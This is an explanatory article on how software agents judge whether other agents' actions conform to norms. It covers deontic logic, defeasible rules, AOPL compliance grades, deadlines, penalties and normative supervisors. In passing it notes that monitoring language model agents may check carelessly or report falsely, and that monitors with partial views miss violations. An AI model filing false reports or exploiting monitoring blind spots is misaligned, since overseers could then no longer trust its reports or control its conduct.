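# How Agents Judge Whether Other Agents' Actions Conform to Their Own Norms

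## What is an agent doing when it checks another agent against its own norms?

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, trading programs, and language models that can send messages and operate software. When several agents share an environment, designers often govern them with norms, which are rules that make an action or outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines human norms similarly, as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do in different situations.

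An agent can use its norms to rule out some of its own options before it acts, or to check whether another agent's action was permitted. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, expect a "norm-capable" agent to do both. It should identify the relevant norms, detect compliance and violations, and decide whether to follow the norms itself in view of the consequences. In a check, the judging agent applies its own norms to the judged agent's behaviour and reaches a verdict of conforming, violating or undetermined.

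Designers had practical reasons for wanting agents to check one another. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) describe the usual arrangement, in which a central component watches all the agents and either prevents violations or penalises them. This component can take a lot of resources to run in a large system, and it is a single point of failure. They propose that the agents monitor one another instead. In their running example, agents post content on the web, a digital signature ties each post to its author, and another agent inspects the post for copyrighted images or abuse before it appears. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave a similar reason for having language model agents report one another: separate monitoring of every agent is hard to scale when many different parties deploy them. However,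 checking takes effort, and an agent with goals of its own may have reasons to check carelessly or report falsely.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, one of these notions is enough to define the rest. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Then:

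- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds, that is, when it is obligatory that *p* not happen;
- *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds, that is, when there is no obligation to refrain from it;
- *p* is optional when neither *p* nor ¬*p* is obligatory.

Every action then falls into exactly one of three classes (obligatory, optional or forbidden), provided that obligations never conflict. If *p* and ¬*p* could both be obligatory, the same action would be both required and forbidden. Both obligatory and optional actions are permitted, so an agent that must log a message is also permitted to log it.

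Obligation resembles necessity in its formal structure, except that whatever is necessarily true is true, while an obligatory action may never happen and forbidden actions often do. An agent needs to check another agent's actions against its own norms only because those actions can violate them.

A set of norms rarely mentions every action an agent could take, so a judging agent needs a policy for the rest. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) follows a common convention under which everything is permitted by default and norms specify the exceptions. An explicit permission therefore matters only where it lifts a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

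### Two agents in an office

Consider two office agents that handle documents for the same firm. The judging agent holds three norms:

1. Sending an internal document to an outsider is forbidden (the sending ban).
2. Sending it to an outsider is permitted if the document has clearance (the clearance exception).
3. The sender must log every sending within an hour (the logging duty).

The other agent has an internal document. It can send the document to a colleague, send it to an outsider, ask for clearance, or wait. If it sends the document to anyone, it must then make a log entry.

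None of the three norms covers asking for clearance, so it is permitted by default. Sending to a colleague is also permitted, but it triggers the duty to log it. Waiting is harmless as long as no log entry is due. If the other agent sent something fifty-nine minutes ago and has not logged it, waiting longer will violate the logging norm, because an agent can violate a norm by failing to act.

### What goes into the check and what comes out

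A check is a function with three inputs: the observed behaviour, the situation in which it took place and the norms applied. Its output is the verdict. In symbols,

check(behaviour, situation, norms) ∈ {conforming, violating, undetermined}.

Behaviour and situation often arrive together in a trace, a recorded sequence of actions and situations. With the office norms, different records lead to these verdicts:

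| What the judging agent has on record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Document sent to an outsider without clearance | Violating (sending ban) |
| Document sent to an outsider with clearance, logged after twenty minutes | Conforming |
| Document sent to an outsider and logged, clearance unknown | Undetermined |
| Document sent to a colleague half an hour ago, not yet logged | Undetermined until the hour is up |
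| Document sent to a colleague two hours ago, never logged | Violating (logging duty) |

The third row assumes that the judging agent distinguishes "I have no record of clearance" from "there was no clearance". An agent that treats the two alike would reach the verdict "violating". Whether an agent distinguishes them depends on the logic it uses to produce verdicts.

The situation is a separate input because the same movement or message can be harmless in one setting and forbidden in another. Criado and Such formalize this by writing a norm as a triple of a modality (obligation or prohibition), a condition and an action. The norm becomes relevant when the situation satisfies the condition. From then on, an agent violates a prohibition by performing the action and an obligation by failing to perform it. In their example, three robots serve six offices under a norm against entering an office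 that another robot occupies. When the robots are in offices *a*, *d* and *e*, the norm yields three specific prohibitions, one against moving into each of those offices. After the robots move, the same norm yields different prohibitions.

In the example's first step, two of the robots enter the occupied office *a* along corridors that have no camera. The monitor sees only the third robot's harmless move, so it finds no violation. Finding no violations is therefore weak evidence of good conduct when the monitor can see only part of what happens.

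Ye and Steinhardt adapt the function to language models. The norms are sentences in plain language, such as a ban on toxic posts, and a function *V* maps an agent's transcript to 0 if the transcript satisfies the norms and to 1 if it violates them. This ideal function has no value for uncertain cases. In their experiments, they approximate it with a language model judge that receives the norms and the agent's last three rounds of activity. The judge returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, with a short justification. The 0.5 score corresponds to "undetermined", and Ye and Steinhardt do not count it as a violation.

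A judging agent does not need to know the other agent's program, goals or reasons, because none of these is among the three inputs. An action conforms if it breaks none of the norms applied. An agent that keeps a document inside the firm out of loyalty therefore conforms just as much as one that would have sent it out but could not find the outsider's address.

In many systems the judging agent cannot inspect those workings, because agents from different owners come and go and nobody publishes their code. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment (2026)*, a research agenda, notes that software for checking building designs against regulations examines a document once, before construction starts, whereas a population of agents that make decisions every day needs continuous checks on what they do.

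Some norms govern an agent's deliberation, such as a rule against forming a plan to deceive, and checking them directly requires access to the agent's internal states. Others, such as a rule against false statements, govern only what the agent says or does. A norm can also cover both, as when a firm forbids *knowingly* sending a document to an outsider. A judging agent that sees only behaviour then has to infer whether the sender acted knowingly or leave the verdict undetermined.

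Monitoring systems also differ in what they record. Some track actions, and others track the states that result. Research on agents has mostly dealt with states, perhaps because a sensor can register a result more easily than a program can recognise an action. In the office, the judging agent might see the message leave, or it might only find the document later in an outsider's possession, which would not show who sent it.

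### Prediction, blame and punishment

Checking whether an action conforms to a norm is different from predicting whether it will happen. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, as summarised in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, separates empirical expectations, which concern how people do and will behave, from normative expectations. Suppose the other office agent has failed to log nine of its last ten sendings. The judging agent can predict with some confidence that the next one will go unlogged too, but the verdict will still be "violating" if it does. Conversely, if an agent that has never written to outsiders unexpectedly sends one a cleared document, it conforms. Computer security has some tools that check actions against rules and others that compare them with usual behaviour. An anomaly detector is of the second kind. It learns what is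 usual in a system and flags departures from it, so it can flag a permitted action and miss a forbidden one that has become routine.

An agent can check whether an action violated a norm without the information it would need to assign blame. Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, argue that a judgement of wrongdoing, in the strict sense, is only a judgement that someone performed an action that a norm forbids, while a judgement of culpability evaluates the person. Their example is someone who accidentally breaks another person's vase. If the norm forbids destroying other people's property and does not mention intention, breaking the vase is a transgression whether or not the person meant to do it, yet most people would not think the person culpable. Similarly, if the judged agent in the office mistypes an address and an uncleared document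 reaches an outsider, the checking agent can reach the verdict "violating" without considering blame.

Everyday judgements of wrongness are looser than this strict sense. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, asked psychology students in France to read short scenarios and rate, from 0 to 6, either how wrong an agent's behaviour was or how much blame the agent deserved. The students first learned the context and whether the agent had acted intentionally. At that stage, intention raised wrongness ratings by 2.98 points and blame ratings by 2.91, and the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The students then learned what had happened to the victim and whether the agent had caused it. Harm and causation raised both ratings, and causation had a slightly larger effect on blame (0.98 points) than on wrongness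 (0.82).

These ratings do not refute Sousa and Swiney's distinction, because "how wrong was it?" is a question of degree, while a norm check determines whether a rule was broken. But they do make it risky to translate "violating" as "wrong", since a human reader is likely to take "wrong" to imply something about intention, which may have played no part in the check. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a wider pattern in which the agent's mental state carries different weight in judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character.

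Deciding to punish someone is a separate step from judging what they did. Sousa and Swiney describe a case from fieldwork in Madagascar where one person knocks over another's bucket and breaks it. If it was an accident, the person apologises and replaces the bucket. If the kick was deliberate, there is a fight, and the village assembly may punish the person by imposing compensation on top of the replacement. Systems of artificial agents also separate these steps. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, one agent may report another, and a mechanism then determines whether to remove the reported agent from the competition. The report may be false, so neither the report nor the removal establishes that a violation took place.

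Designers can sometimes avoid the sequence by making a violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. For example, the firm's mail server could block any uncleared document from being sent to an outside address. Checks matter for the violations that such barriers don't prevent.

### Whose norms the judging agent applies

A verdict depends on the norms used in the check, and an office with two agents may contain three different sets. The firm has its rules. In research on multi-agent systems, an institution like the firm can be a machine-readable list of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. The judging agent has its own norms, and it may have copied the firm's rules, added to them or misunderstood them. The judged agent may also have its own norms.

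The three sets of norms coincide if the firm installs the same rules in every agent and nobody changes them. Otherwise they can come to differ even if no one misbehaves. Suppose the firm lets its agents send internal documents to outside auditors without clearance, but the judging agent never received that rule. When it sees another agent send such a document, it judges the action "violating", which is correct by its own norms but mistaken as a claim about the firm's. The judged agent may have only a norm against sending customers' names to anyone, and by that norm, too, it has done nothing wrong. "Violating" always means "violating these norms", so the norms can safely go unnamed only when everybody knows which ones are meant.

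Holding a norm is also different from obeying it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan study agents that weigh their goals against an organisation's norms and sanctions, and that may break a norm and accept the sanction when that serves them better overall. Such an agent could share all three office norms and still send the uncleared document. The judging agent can make a blind judgement, using only its own beliefs and norms and the judged agent's behaviour. It would therefore reach the same verdict about this agent as about one that had never heard of clearance.

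## How does an agent decide whether an observed action is permitted or forbidden?

A judging agent that has chosen which norms to apply still has to get from a record of behaviour to a verdict. It does so in four steps:

1. Describe the action and the situation in the vocabulary of the norms.
2. Find the norms whose conditions hold in that situation.
3. Apply exceptions and priorities where those norms conflict.
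4. Read off the verdict from the norms that still apply.

People who know their office's rules go through these steps without noticing, but a program needs explicit instructions for each one. Two programs given the same norms in English can reach opposite verdicts because their designers wrote those instructions differently.

### Translating behaviour into the norms' vocabulary

Records of behaviour are usually more concrete than norms. A mail log might show that a file went to a certain address at 10:04, while the ban covers sending "internal documents" to "outsiders". *Counts-as* rules, or constitutive norms, connect the two by stating that "in context *c*, *A* counts as *B*", where *A* is usually the more concrete concept. In the office, sending a file to an address outside the firm's domain could count as sending it to an outsider. Counts-as rules do not forbid anything by themselves.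 Prohibitions do, and the literature groups them with obligations and permissions as regulative norms.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, illustrates the difference with traffic regulations. Proceeding at a red light is forbidden, but turning right is permitted if it is safe. A human driver understands that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. A program can recognise this only if it also has the rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Without that rule, the prohibition would not cover right turns, and a driver who turned right into a cyclist's path would not have violated any regulation.

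"Safe" needs a definition too. Neufeld suggests that moving within one metre of another object could count as unsafe. If a car then turns right at a red light half a metre from a cyclist, the permission does not apply and the verdict is "violating". This definition cannot establish that a turn on an empty road is safe, because it only gives a condition for being unsafe. Whoever writes the norms has to add a default, such as treating a turn as safe unless something makes it unsafe. The agent will then judge any dangerous manoeuvre that nobody listed as unsafe to be conforming.

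Counts-as rules can also form chains. Neufeld gives the player in a version of Pac-Man a single obligation, to be benevolent at all times. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent, so eating blue ghosts is forbidden even though the obligation does not mention them. Another agent could accept the obligation, deny that ghosts are people, and find nothing wrong with eating them.

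### Exceptions and provable prohibitions

In classical logic, a norm that forbids an action and a norm that permits it contradict each other, and anything at all follows from a contradiction. Neufeld therefore uses *defeasible deontic logic*, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. It has three kinds of rule:

- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions. "Turning right counts as proceeding" is strict.
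- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prohibitions with exceptions take this form.
- A *defeater* (⇝) cannot establish any conclusion. It can only block the conclusion of a defeasible rule, which makes it suitable for explicit permissions.

Two of the office norms look like this, with a subscript to mark rules about what is obligatory:

internal ⇒ₒ ¬send_out (the sending ban)

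cleared ⇝ₒ send_out (the clearance exception)

The sending ban is written as an obligation not to send. The exception for cleared documents only stops the ban from taking effect, and does not oblige anyone to send them.

A prohibition is *defeasibly provable* if some rule whose condition holds supports it and no fact or conflicting rule defeats it. Neufeld writes this as +∂ₒ¬*a*, where *a* is the action. A stronger tag, +Δ, marks conclusions that follow from facts and strict rules alone. The tag −∂ marks a conclusion as refuted, either because its opposite is provable or because an exhaustive search has found no proof. A theorem prover can compute all the tags in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The action was a violation if +∂ₒ¬*a* is among the results; otherwise, Neufeld's check treats it as compliant.

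Because −∂ has a two-part definition, a prohibition defeated by an exception gets the same tag as one that can't be proved because facts are missing. Suppose a document went to an outsider and the judging agent has no record of whether there was clearance. Under the two rules above, nothing triggers the defeater, so the ban is provable and the agent judges the action "violating". A designer could also have written the norms as one rule, under which sending is forbidden if the document is internal and *not* cleared. The missing fact would then block the prohibition, and the agent would judge the same action compliant. Both versions are reasonable translations of the English. To reach "undetermined", the agent can run the check twice, once assuming clearance and once assuming none, and withhold judgement if the results differ.

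Priorities settle conflicts between defeasible rules. In Neufeld's example, exceeding the speed limit is forbidden, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed. If the hospital rule has priority, the check finds no violation, although the parent did break the speed limit. Neufeld thinks this result is right when the emergency was outside the driver's control, but less clearly right when an agent's own earlier choices left it unable to obey every norm. If neither rule has priority, neither conclusion can be proved, so the prohibition fails and the check again finds no violation, this time because of an oversight in how the norms were written.

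### AOPL and its grades of compliance

The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008, can register such gaps and conflicts. Meyer and Inclezan (2021) point out in *APIA* that its compliance checks take the perspective of an outside observer who analyses all agents' actions after they happen, which is also the position of a judging agent.

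An AOPL policy contains authorisations, which settle whether an action is permitted, and obligations. A strict authorisation has the form "*permitted*(*e*) if *condition*" or "¬*permitted*(*e*) if *condition*", where *e* is a single action. The word "normally" in front of a rule makes it defeasible, and a statement *prefer*(*d*₁, *d*₂) gives defeasible rule *d*₁ priority over *d*₂. A program then translates the policy and the current state of the world into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A defeasible permission with the label *d* becomes:

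permitted(*e*) ← condition, not ab(*d*), not ¬permitted(*e*)

Under this rule, *e* is permitted if the condition holds, no preferred rule has overridden this one, and nothing shows that *e* is not permitted. Here "not" means that a statement has not been proved, while ¬ means that it has been shown to be false. A solver searches for *answer sets*, which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. In a given state, a policy may have one answer set, several, or none.

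*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) further develops an example from Gelfond and Lobo that shows why the number matters. A military officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorised, but a colonel is. Suppose a colonel authorises a mission and then takes command of it.

- If both rules are strict, they contradict each other and there is no answer set. The policy is inconsistent and yields no verdict.
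- If both are defeasible and neither has priority, there are two answer sets. The colonel's action is permitted in one and forbidden in the other, which Inclezan calls ambiguity.
- If both are defeasible and the rule about colonels has priority, there is one answer set, and the action is permitted.

AOPL grades an action by what the policy *entails*, meaning what appears in every answer set. The action is

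- *strongly compliant* if the policy entails *permitted*(*e*);
- *weakly compliant* if the policy does not entail ¬*permitted*(*e*);
- *non-compliant* if the policy entails ¬*permitted*(*e*).

Inclezan proves that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant, since a consistent policy that entails the permission cannot also entail its negation. Taken literally, the definition of weak compliance also covers the colonel's ambiguous action, because only one of the two answer sets forbids it. Later papers on AOPL therefore replace "weakly compliant" with *underspecified*, which applies to actions that the policy neither permits nor forbids.

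Another difficulty arises when an agent does several things at once. In Inclezan's statement of the definitions, a combined action is non-compliant if *every* part is forbidden, whereas in Meyer and Inclezan's, one forbidden part is enough. If an agent sends a cleared and an uncleared document at the same time, the combination is non-compliant only under the second version. A judging agent can avoid the problem by judging each sending separately.

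### When no norm covers the action

Strongly compliant actions conform to the norms, and non-compliant actions violate them. The judging agent needs its own policy for underspecified actions. Meyer and Inclezan describe an agent, Alice, who wants to greet her colleague Bob. One rule permits this if he is not busy, and another permits it if he is busy but she has knocked on the door. If Bob is busy and Alice has not knocked, neither rule applies, so greeting him would be only weakly compliant. Greeting him would be non-compliant if he were also her supervisor and a further rule forbade greeting a busy supervisor.

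Suppose another agent watches Alice greet Bob, who is not her supervisor, without knocking. If everything is permitted by default, as Criado and Such assume, she has conformed. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) adopts the same convention, and Neufeld's check has the same effect because it reacts only to provable prohibitions. But whoever wrote the rule about knocking probably meant that people should not walk in on a busy colleague unannounced. Inclezan warns that underspecification may reflect such an oversight. A third verdict, besides permitted and forbidden, brings the oversight to someone's attention instead of hiding it as default permission does.

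The drawback of a third verdict, "undetermined", is that it would apply too often. People would soon stop reading reports from a judging agent that returned it whenever a colleague opened a calendar. Meyer and Inclezan let a human controller choose how an agent treats its own underspecified options. In "paranoid" mode the agent avoids them as though they were forbidden, and in "subordinate" mode it accepts them. The paranoid mode is harder to defend for a judging agent, because avoiding a harmless action only loses an opportunity, while reporting one as a violation accuses someone of breaking a rule that does not exist. The realistic choice for underspecified actions is therefore between "conforming" and "undetermined".

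Inclezan's analysis suggests a way to combine them. It distinguishes actions that no rule mentions from actions that have rules whose conditions do not hold. The judging agent could permit opening a calendar by default, since no rule mentions it, and return "undetermined" for Alice's greeting, where rules exist but their conditions do not hold. This works only if the rules state permissions as well as prohibitions. If the office's only rule prohibited sending *uncleared* documents to outsiders, sending a cleared document would also have a rule whose condition fails, and the agent would needlessly withhold judgement.

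### Obligations, omissions and deadlines

For obligations, AOPL classes an agent as compliant in a given state if it does everything it is obliged to do there and nothing it is obliged to refrain from, and as non-compliant otherwise. There is no middle grade because an agent under no obligation has nothing to comply with.

Unlike traditional deontic logic, AOPL does not treat "forbidden" and "obliged to refrain" as equivalent, although Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, show that two extra rules can make them so. Without such rules, a policy can both oblige and forbid the same action and still be formally consistent. Inclezan adds to the military example a rule that officers must command a mission if a superior orders them to. An officer ordered to command a mission they authorised will then violate one rule by obeying and another by refusing. Inclezan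 ranks this type of conflict as the most urgent of those between authorisations and obligations, and her framework reports the clashing rules to the policy's author. A judging agent should also look for such conflicts, because the officer will violate the policy whatever they do.

Deadlines create a different problem. AOPL assesses obligations one state at a time, but an agent with an hour to log a sending does nothing wrong in any particular minute of that hour. To judge the omission, the judging agent needs a trace. Shams and colleagues define compliance over a sequence of timed actions. Each of their norms has five parts:

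⟨type, trigger, target, deadline, cost⟩

The type is obligation or prohibition. The trigger is an action that activates the norm, and the target is the action that the norm requires or forbids. The cost is the penalty for a violation. If the trigger starts at time *t* and takes *d* units, and the deadline is *k* units, the *compliance period* is

[*t* + *d*, *t* + *d* + *k*),

so it begins when the trigger ends and stops just before the deadline. An agent fulfils an obligation by starting the target action within this period, and violates a prohibition by doing the same.

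The paper's examples come from an earthquake response. Once a response team detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution within 2 time units or incur a penalty of 10. If detection starts at time 5 and takes one unit, the compliance period runs from 6 up to 8, so stopping the water at 7 is in time but 8 is too late. The team is also forbidden to build a shelter within 3 units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5. If shock detection starts at time 3 and takes one unit, a shelter begun at 5 violates the norm and one begun at 7 does not.

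For some norms, the target action has to finish as well as start within the period. An obligation to block the main road within 5 units of detecting an earthquake is one example, because the road is not blocked until the work ends. Shams and colleagues apply the same reading to a prohibition on blocking the road. An agent that starts inside the period and finishes just after it has therefore not violated the norm, even though it spent most of the forbidden time putting up barriers. Whoever writes a norm has to decide whether the action must finish within the period to count, and the judging agent has to know what they decided.

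Obligations and prohibitions also become decidable at different times. The judging agent can tell that an obligation has been fulfilled as soon as the other agent performs the required action, but it can establish a violation only at the deadline. It may see the violation of a prohibition at once, but it can be certain of compliance only when the period ends. Shams and colleagues avoid open cases by assuming that every deadline falls before the end of the trace. They add that one could instead count all pending norms as fulfilled, or all as violated. These conventions suit the evaluation of a finished plan. A judging agent that watches others as they work will constantly encounter norms whose deadlines have not passed, and "undetermined" describes those norms better.

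Each time the trigger occurs, it creates a new instance of the norm with its own deadline. Sending two documents ten minutes apart therefore creates two logging duties. Read literally, the definition allows a single log entry to fulfil both if it is made while their compliance periods overlap. If the firm wants a separate entry for each document, the target action has to be "log this document" rather than just "log".

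Some norms about sequences need no deadline, because the current state can show whether the earlier steps were done. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a mining robot that must collect gold first, then silver, then iron. They express this order as two obligations: not to collect silver without already having gold, and not to collect iron without already having silver. An observer who knows what the robot is carrying can judge each collection when it happens.

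The norms may also change during a long trace. Glaze and Inclezan's agent checks each past action against the settings in force at the time, as with laws that do not apply retrospectively. Meyer and Inclezan's planning agent instead treats all its past actions as compliant, so that it can still look for compliant actions after a point where it had no acceptable option. An agent that judges others cannot do this, because it judges only past actions.

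### The office example in full

The judging agent can now apply all four steps to the office norms. It treats the sending ban as a defeasible rule, the clearance exception as a defeater, and the logging duty as an obligation with a compliance period of sixty minutes from the end of the sending. In all three cases, the record shows an internal document and an address outside the firm's domain, which counts as an outsider.

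| | Uncleared sending | Cleared sending, logged at minute 20 | Cleared sending, no log entry by minute 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms whose conditions hold | Sending ban, logging duty | Sending ban, clearance exception, logging duty | Sending ban, clearance exception, logging duty |
| Effect of exceptions | None, so the prohibition is provable | The exception defeats the ban | The exception defeats the ban |
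| Verdict on the sending | Violating | Conforming | Conforming |
| Verdict on the logging | Depends on the log | Conforming | Undetermined |
| Overall verdict | Violating | Conforming | Undetermined |

The agent combines the verdicts by returning "violating" if any norm has been broken, "undetermined" if none has been broken but at least one is still open, and "conforming" otherwise. The uncleared sending is therefore a violation from the moment it happens, even if it is logged on time. The cleared sending that is still unlogged at minute 40 is undetermined, so the agent has to check again later. A log entry at minute 55 would make the verdict "conforming", and if there is none by minute 60, the verdict becomes "violating". If the agent instead does not know whether a document had clearance, waiting may never help, and it has to find more evidence.

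The choice of logic affects how much the agent can conclude about the cleared sending. In defeasible deontic logic, the clearance exception is a defeater, so the agent can conclude only that no prohibition is provable. In AOPL, the designer could write "normally permitted if cleared" and give that rule priority over the ban. The sending would then be strongly compliant, and the agent could name the rule that allowed it.

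### Penalties and explanations

The verdict "violating" does not distinguish an agent that drives slightly too fast from one that ignores a stopped school bus. It can also be too coarse within a single situation. Neufeld discusses *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which come into force when an agent violates another norm. Suppose an agent can ask for clearance, wait, or forward a document to a colleague. It ought to ask, and if it does not ask, it ought at least to wait. Because the agent can do only one of these at a time, the obligation to ask forbids both waiting and forwarding. Neufeld's check therefore assigns them the same penalty, even though waiting is better. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates.

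Tummala and Inclezan have since added penalties to AOPL, in an extension they call AOPL-P. A designer attaches points to a rule, and the program records a penalty whenever an agent

- performs an action that is not permitted,
- omits an action that it is obliged to perform, or
- performs an action that it is obliged to refrain from.

Agents can break both defeasible rules and strict rules, which have no exceptions, and either kind can carry a penalty. In the paper's traffic example, one rule forbids exceeding the limit by more than 5 mph where the limit is below 55 mph. A violation adds 1 point if the driver is less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points at 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points above that. On one sample route, the driver passes a "Do not enter" sign and breaks the speed rule on all four road segments. Each of the five violations adds 3 points, for a total of 15, and the output lists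 the rule and time step for each.

AOPL-P is designed for agents that plan their own actions, but its penalty rules depend only on the policy, the state and what the agent did, so they would work equally well on another agent's trace. The totals call for some caution because Tummala and Inclezan chose their three-point scale for illustration and want experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set real values. The totals also depend on how time is divided, since the program adds a penalty at every time step in which an agent fails to comply. An agent that should have stopped for pedestrians over three consecutive steps accumulates 9 points, but would accumulate only 3 if the same events were treated as a single step. Scores are therefore comparable only between traces with the same time steps.

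The record of penalties can also help explain a program's conclusions. Inclezan links each formal rule to its original English sentence, so that a program can quote the rule behind a conclusion. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses these sentences to answer questions such as "why this rather than that?". Its program schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. When a user asks why a nurse, Zelda, has 3 February off, the program computes a new schedule in which she must work that day. The new schedule incurs a 3-point penalty for breaking the rule that Zelda's first day off must be a Saturday, and the program looks up that rule and presents it as the reason.

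Twelve people read two such explanations, and for each one 75% answered that it made sense without rereading. The second explained why a nurse called Howard did not have a certain day shift, and five of the twelve wanted more information, with good reason. The solver had not finished its search when the program stopped it, after a five-second stall, and used the best schedule found so far. An unfinished search cannot establish the explanation's claim that all possible schedules would violate some policy.

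A judging agent can often explain a verdict with much less computation, because it only has to change a fact about one action. For the document sent without clearance, the agent adds clearance to the record and repeats the check. It can no longer prove that sending the document was prohibited, so it can report that the lack of clearance made the sending a violation of the ban.

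## How is judging one action related to computing everything an agent may do?

An agent that is about to act needs to know which of its options the norms leave open. An agent that judges a colleague needs to know this about only one option, the one the colleague took. The two tasks are linked because an action conforms exactly when it belongs to the permissible set. If *A* is the set of actions available in a situation, the permissible set is

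*P* = {*a* ∈ *A* : check(*a*, situation, norms) ≠ violating}.

An agent that can check single actions can therefore build *P* by checking every member of *A*, and an agent that already has *P* can judge an action by looking it up. Suppose the other office agent has an internal document without clearance and no log entry due. Checking its four possible actions rules out sending the document to an outsider, so *P* contains the other three, which are sending it to a colleague, asking for clearance and waiting. If the agent then asks for clearance, the judging agent can judge this to be conforming with either one new check or one lookup. Lookup saves work when many agents face the same situation, because the judging agent needs to do the four checks only once.

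The equivalence holds only if both tasks use the same inputs. The set has to contain the judged agent's options, which may differ from the judging agent's own. If only the judged agent has the authority to grant clearance, granting it will be missing from the judging agent's permissible set, although no norm forbids it. Both tasks also have to treat actions that no norm covers in the same way. For example, an agent that plans in Meyer and Inclezan's "paranoid" mode should not judge others by the set it plans with, because that set leaves out actions that no norm forbids.

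### Building the set by elimination

Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, build the permissible set by starting with everything an agent can do and striking out what the norms prohibit. Their example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. A robot can move one square north, south, east or west, and it prefers moves that bring in more waste. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares with the robot in the middle, and eight norms govern how far two robots' areas may overlap after a move. Three of them are enough to show the method:

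- A robot may never move so that the areas overlap in all nine squares, which would put both robots on the same square.
- If the areas overlap in six squares, the robot must move so that they still overlap in at least four.
- A robot may move so that the areas overlap in six squares only if they already overlap in at least four.

Suppose a second robot stands on the square directly east of the first, so that their areas overlap in six squares. The first robot's options are:

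| Move | Overlap afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| East | 9 squares | Prohibited by the first norm |
| West | 3 squares | Prohibited by the second norm |
| North | 4 squares | Permitted |
| South | 4 squares | Permitted |

The permissible set is {north, south}. The robot may not back away, which is odd, but Odelstad and Boman are interested in the form of the norms and do not consider whether they are reasonable.

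Each of the four moves is ruled out or kept based only on what it would bring about. A judging agent that sees the robot go south therefore needs only the last row of the table, which is a quarter of the work.

But the judging agent may need to know more than where the robot ended up. Odelstad and Boman classify norms by whether an agent may bring a condition about, whether it may bring about the opposite, and whether it may leave things as they are. These three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, but it is logically impossible for the agent to be allowed none of the three, so seven types remain. For some types, the resulting state is enough to judge the action, as with the ban on sharing a square. Others prohibit only a change. If a robot may leave a gate shut but may not shut it, a judging agent that finds the gate shut can't tell whether the robot broke the norm unless it knows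 that the gate was open before.

### A supervisor that filters and judges

The normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same mechanism for both tasks. It is a separate module attached to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic and adds constraints that limit the agent to one action at a time. A theorem prover derives the conclusions, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the most promising remaining action.

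In later work, Neufeld used the supervisor to judge actions that the agent had already chosen. During training, the supervisor applies a penalty whenever it can prove that the chosen action was forbidden. This requires a conclusion about that action only, not the whole set of permissible actions. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) describe the same two uses, masking actions in advance and punishing violations when they occur, and note that a supervisor can do both.

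Neufeld compared them in the version of Pac-Man where eating a blue ghost is forbidden. The first test used a five-by-three grid with eleven food pellets, one randomly moving ghost, and one power pellet that lets Pac-Man eat the ghost. Pac-Man gains 500 points for finishing the food, loses 500 if the ghost catches it, and loses one point per time step. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, so breaking the norm raises the score. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

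| How the agent used the norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter during the test games | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had trained without any norms and its strategy depended on moves that the filter blocked. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back when it reaches private land that its route didn't account for. The penalties let the agent plan around the prohibition from the start, and they cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth. With both the filter and the penalties, Pac-Man ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it swallowed the power pellet.

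The filter and the penalties relied on the same verdicts, so these results do not show whether judging single actions is more or less accurate than computing the set of permitted actions. The two methods differed in when the agent received the verdicts. An agent that learns of a prohibition only when it reaches the forbidden option has already lost the chance to go another way.

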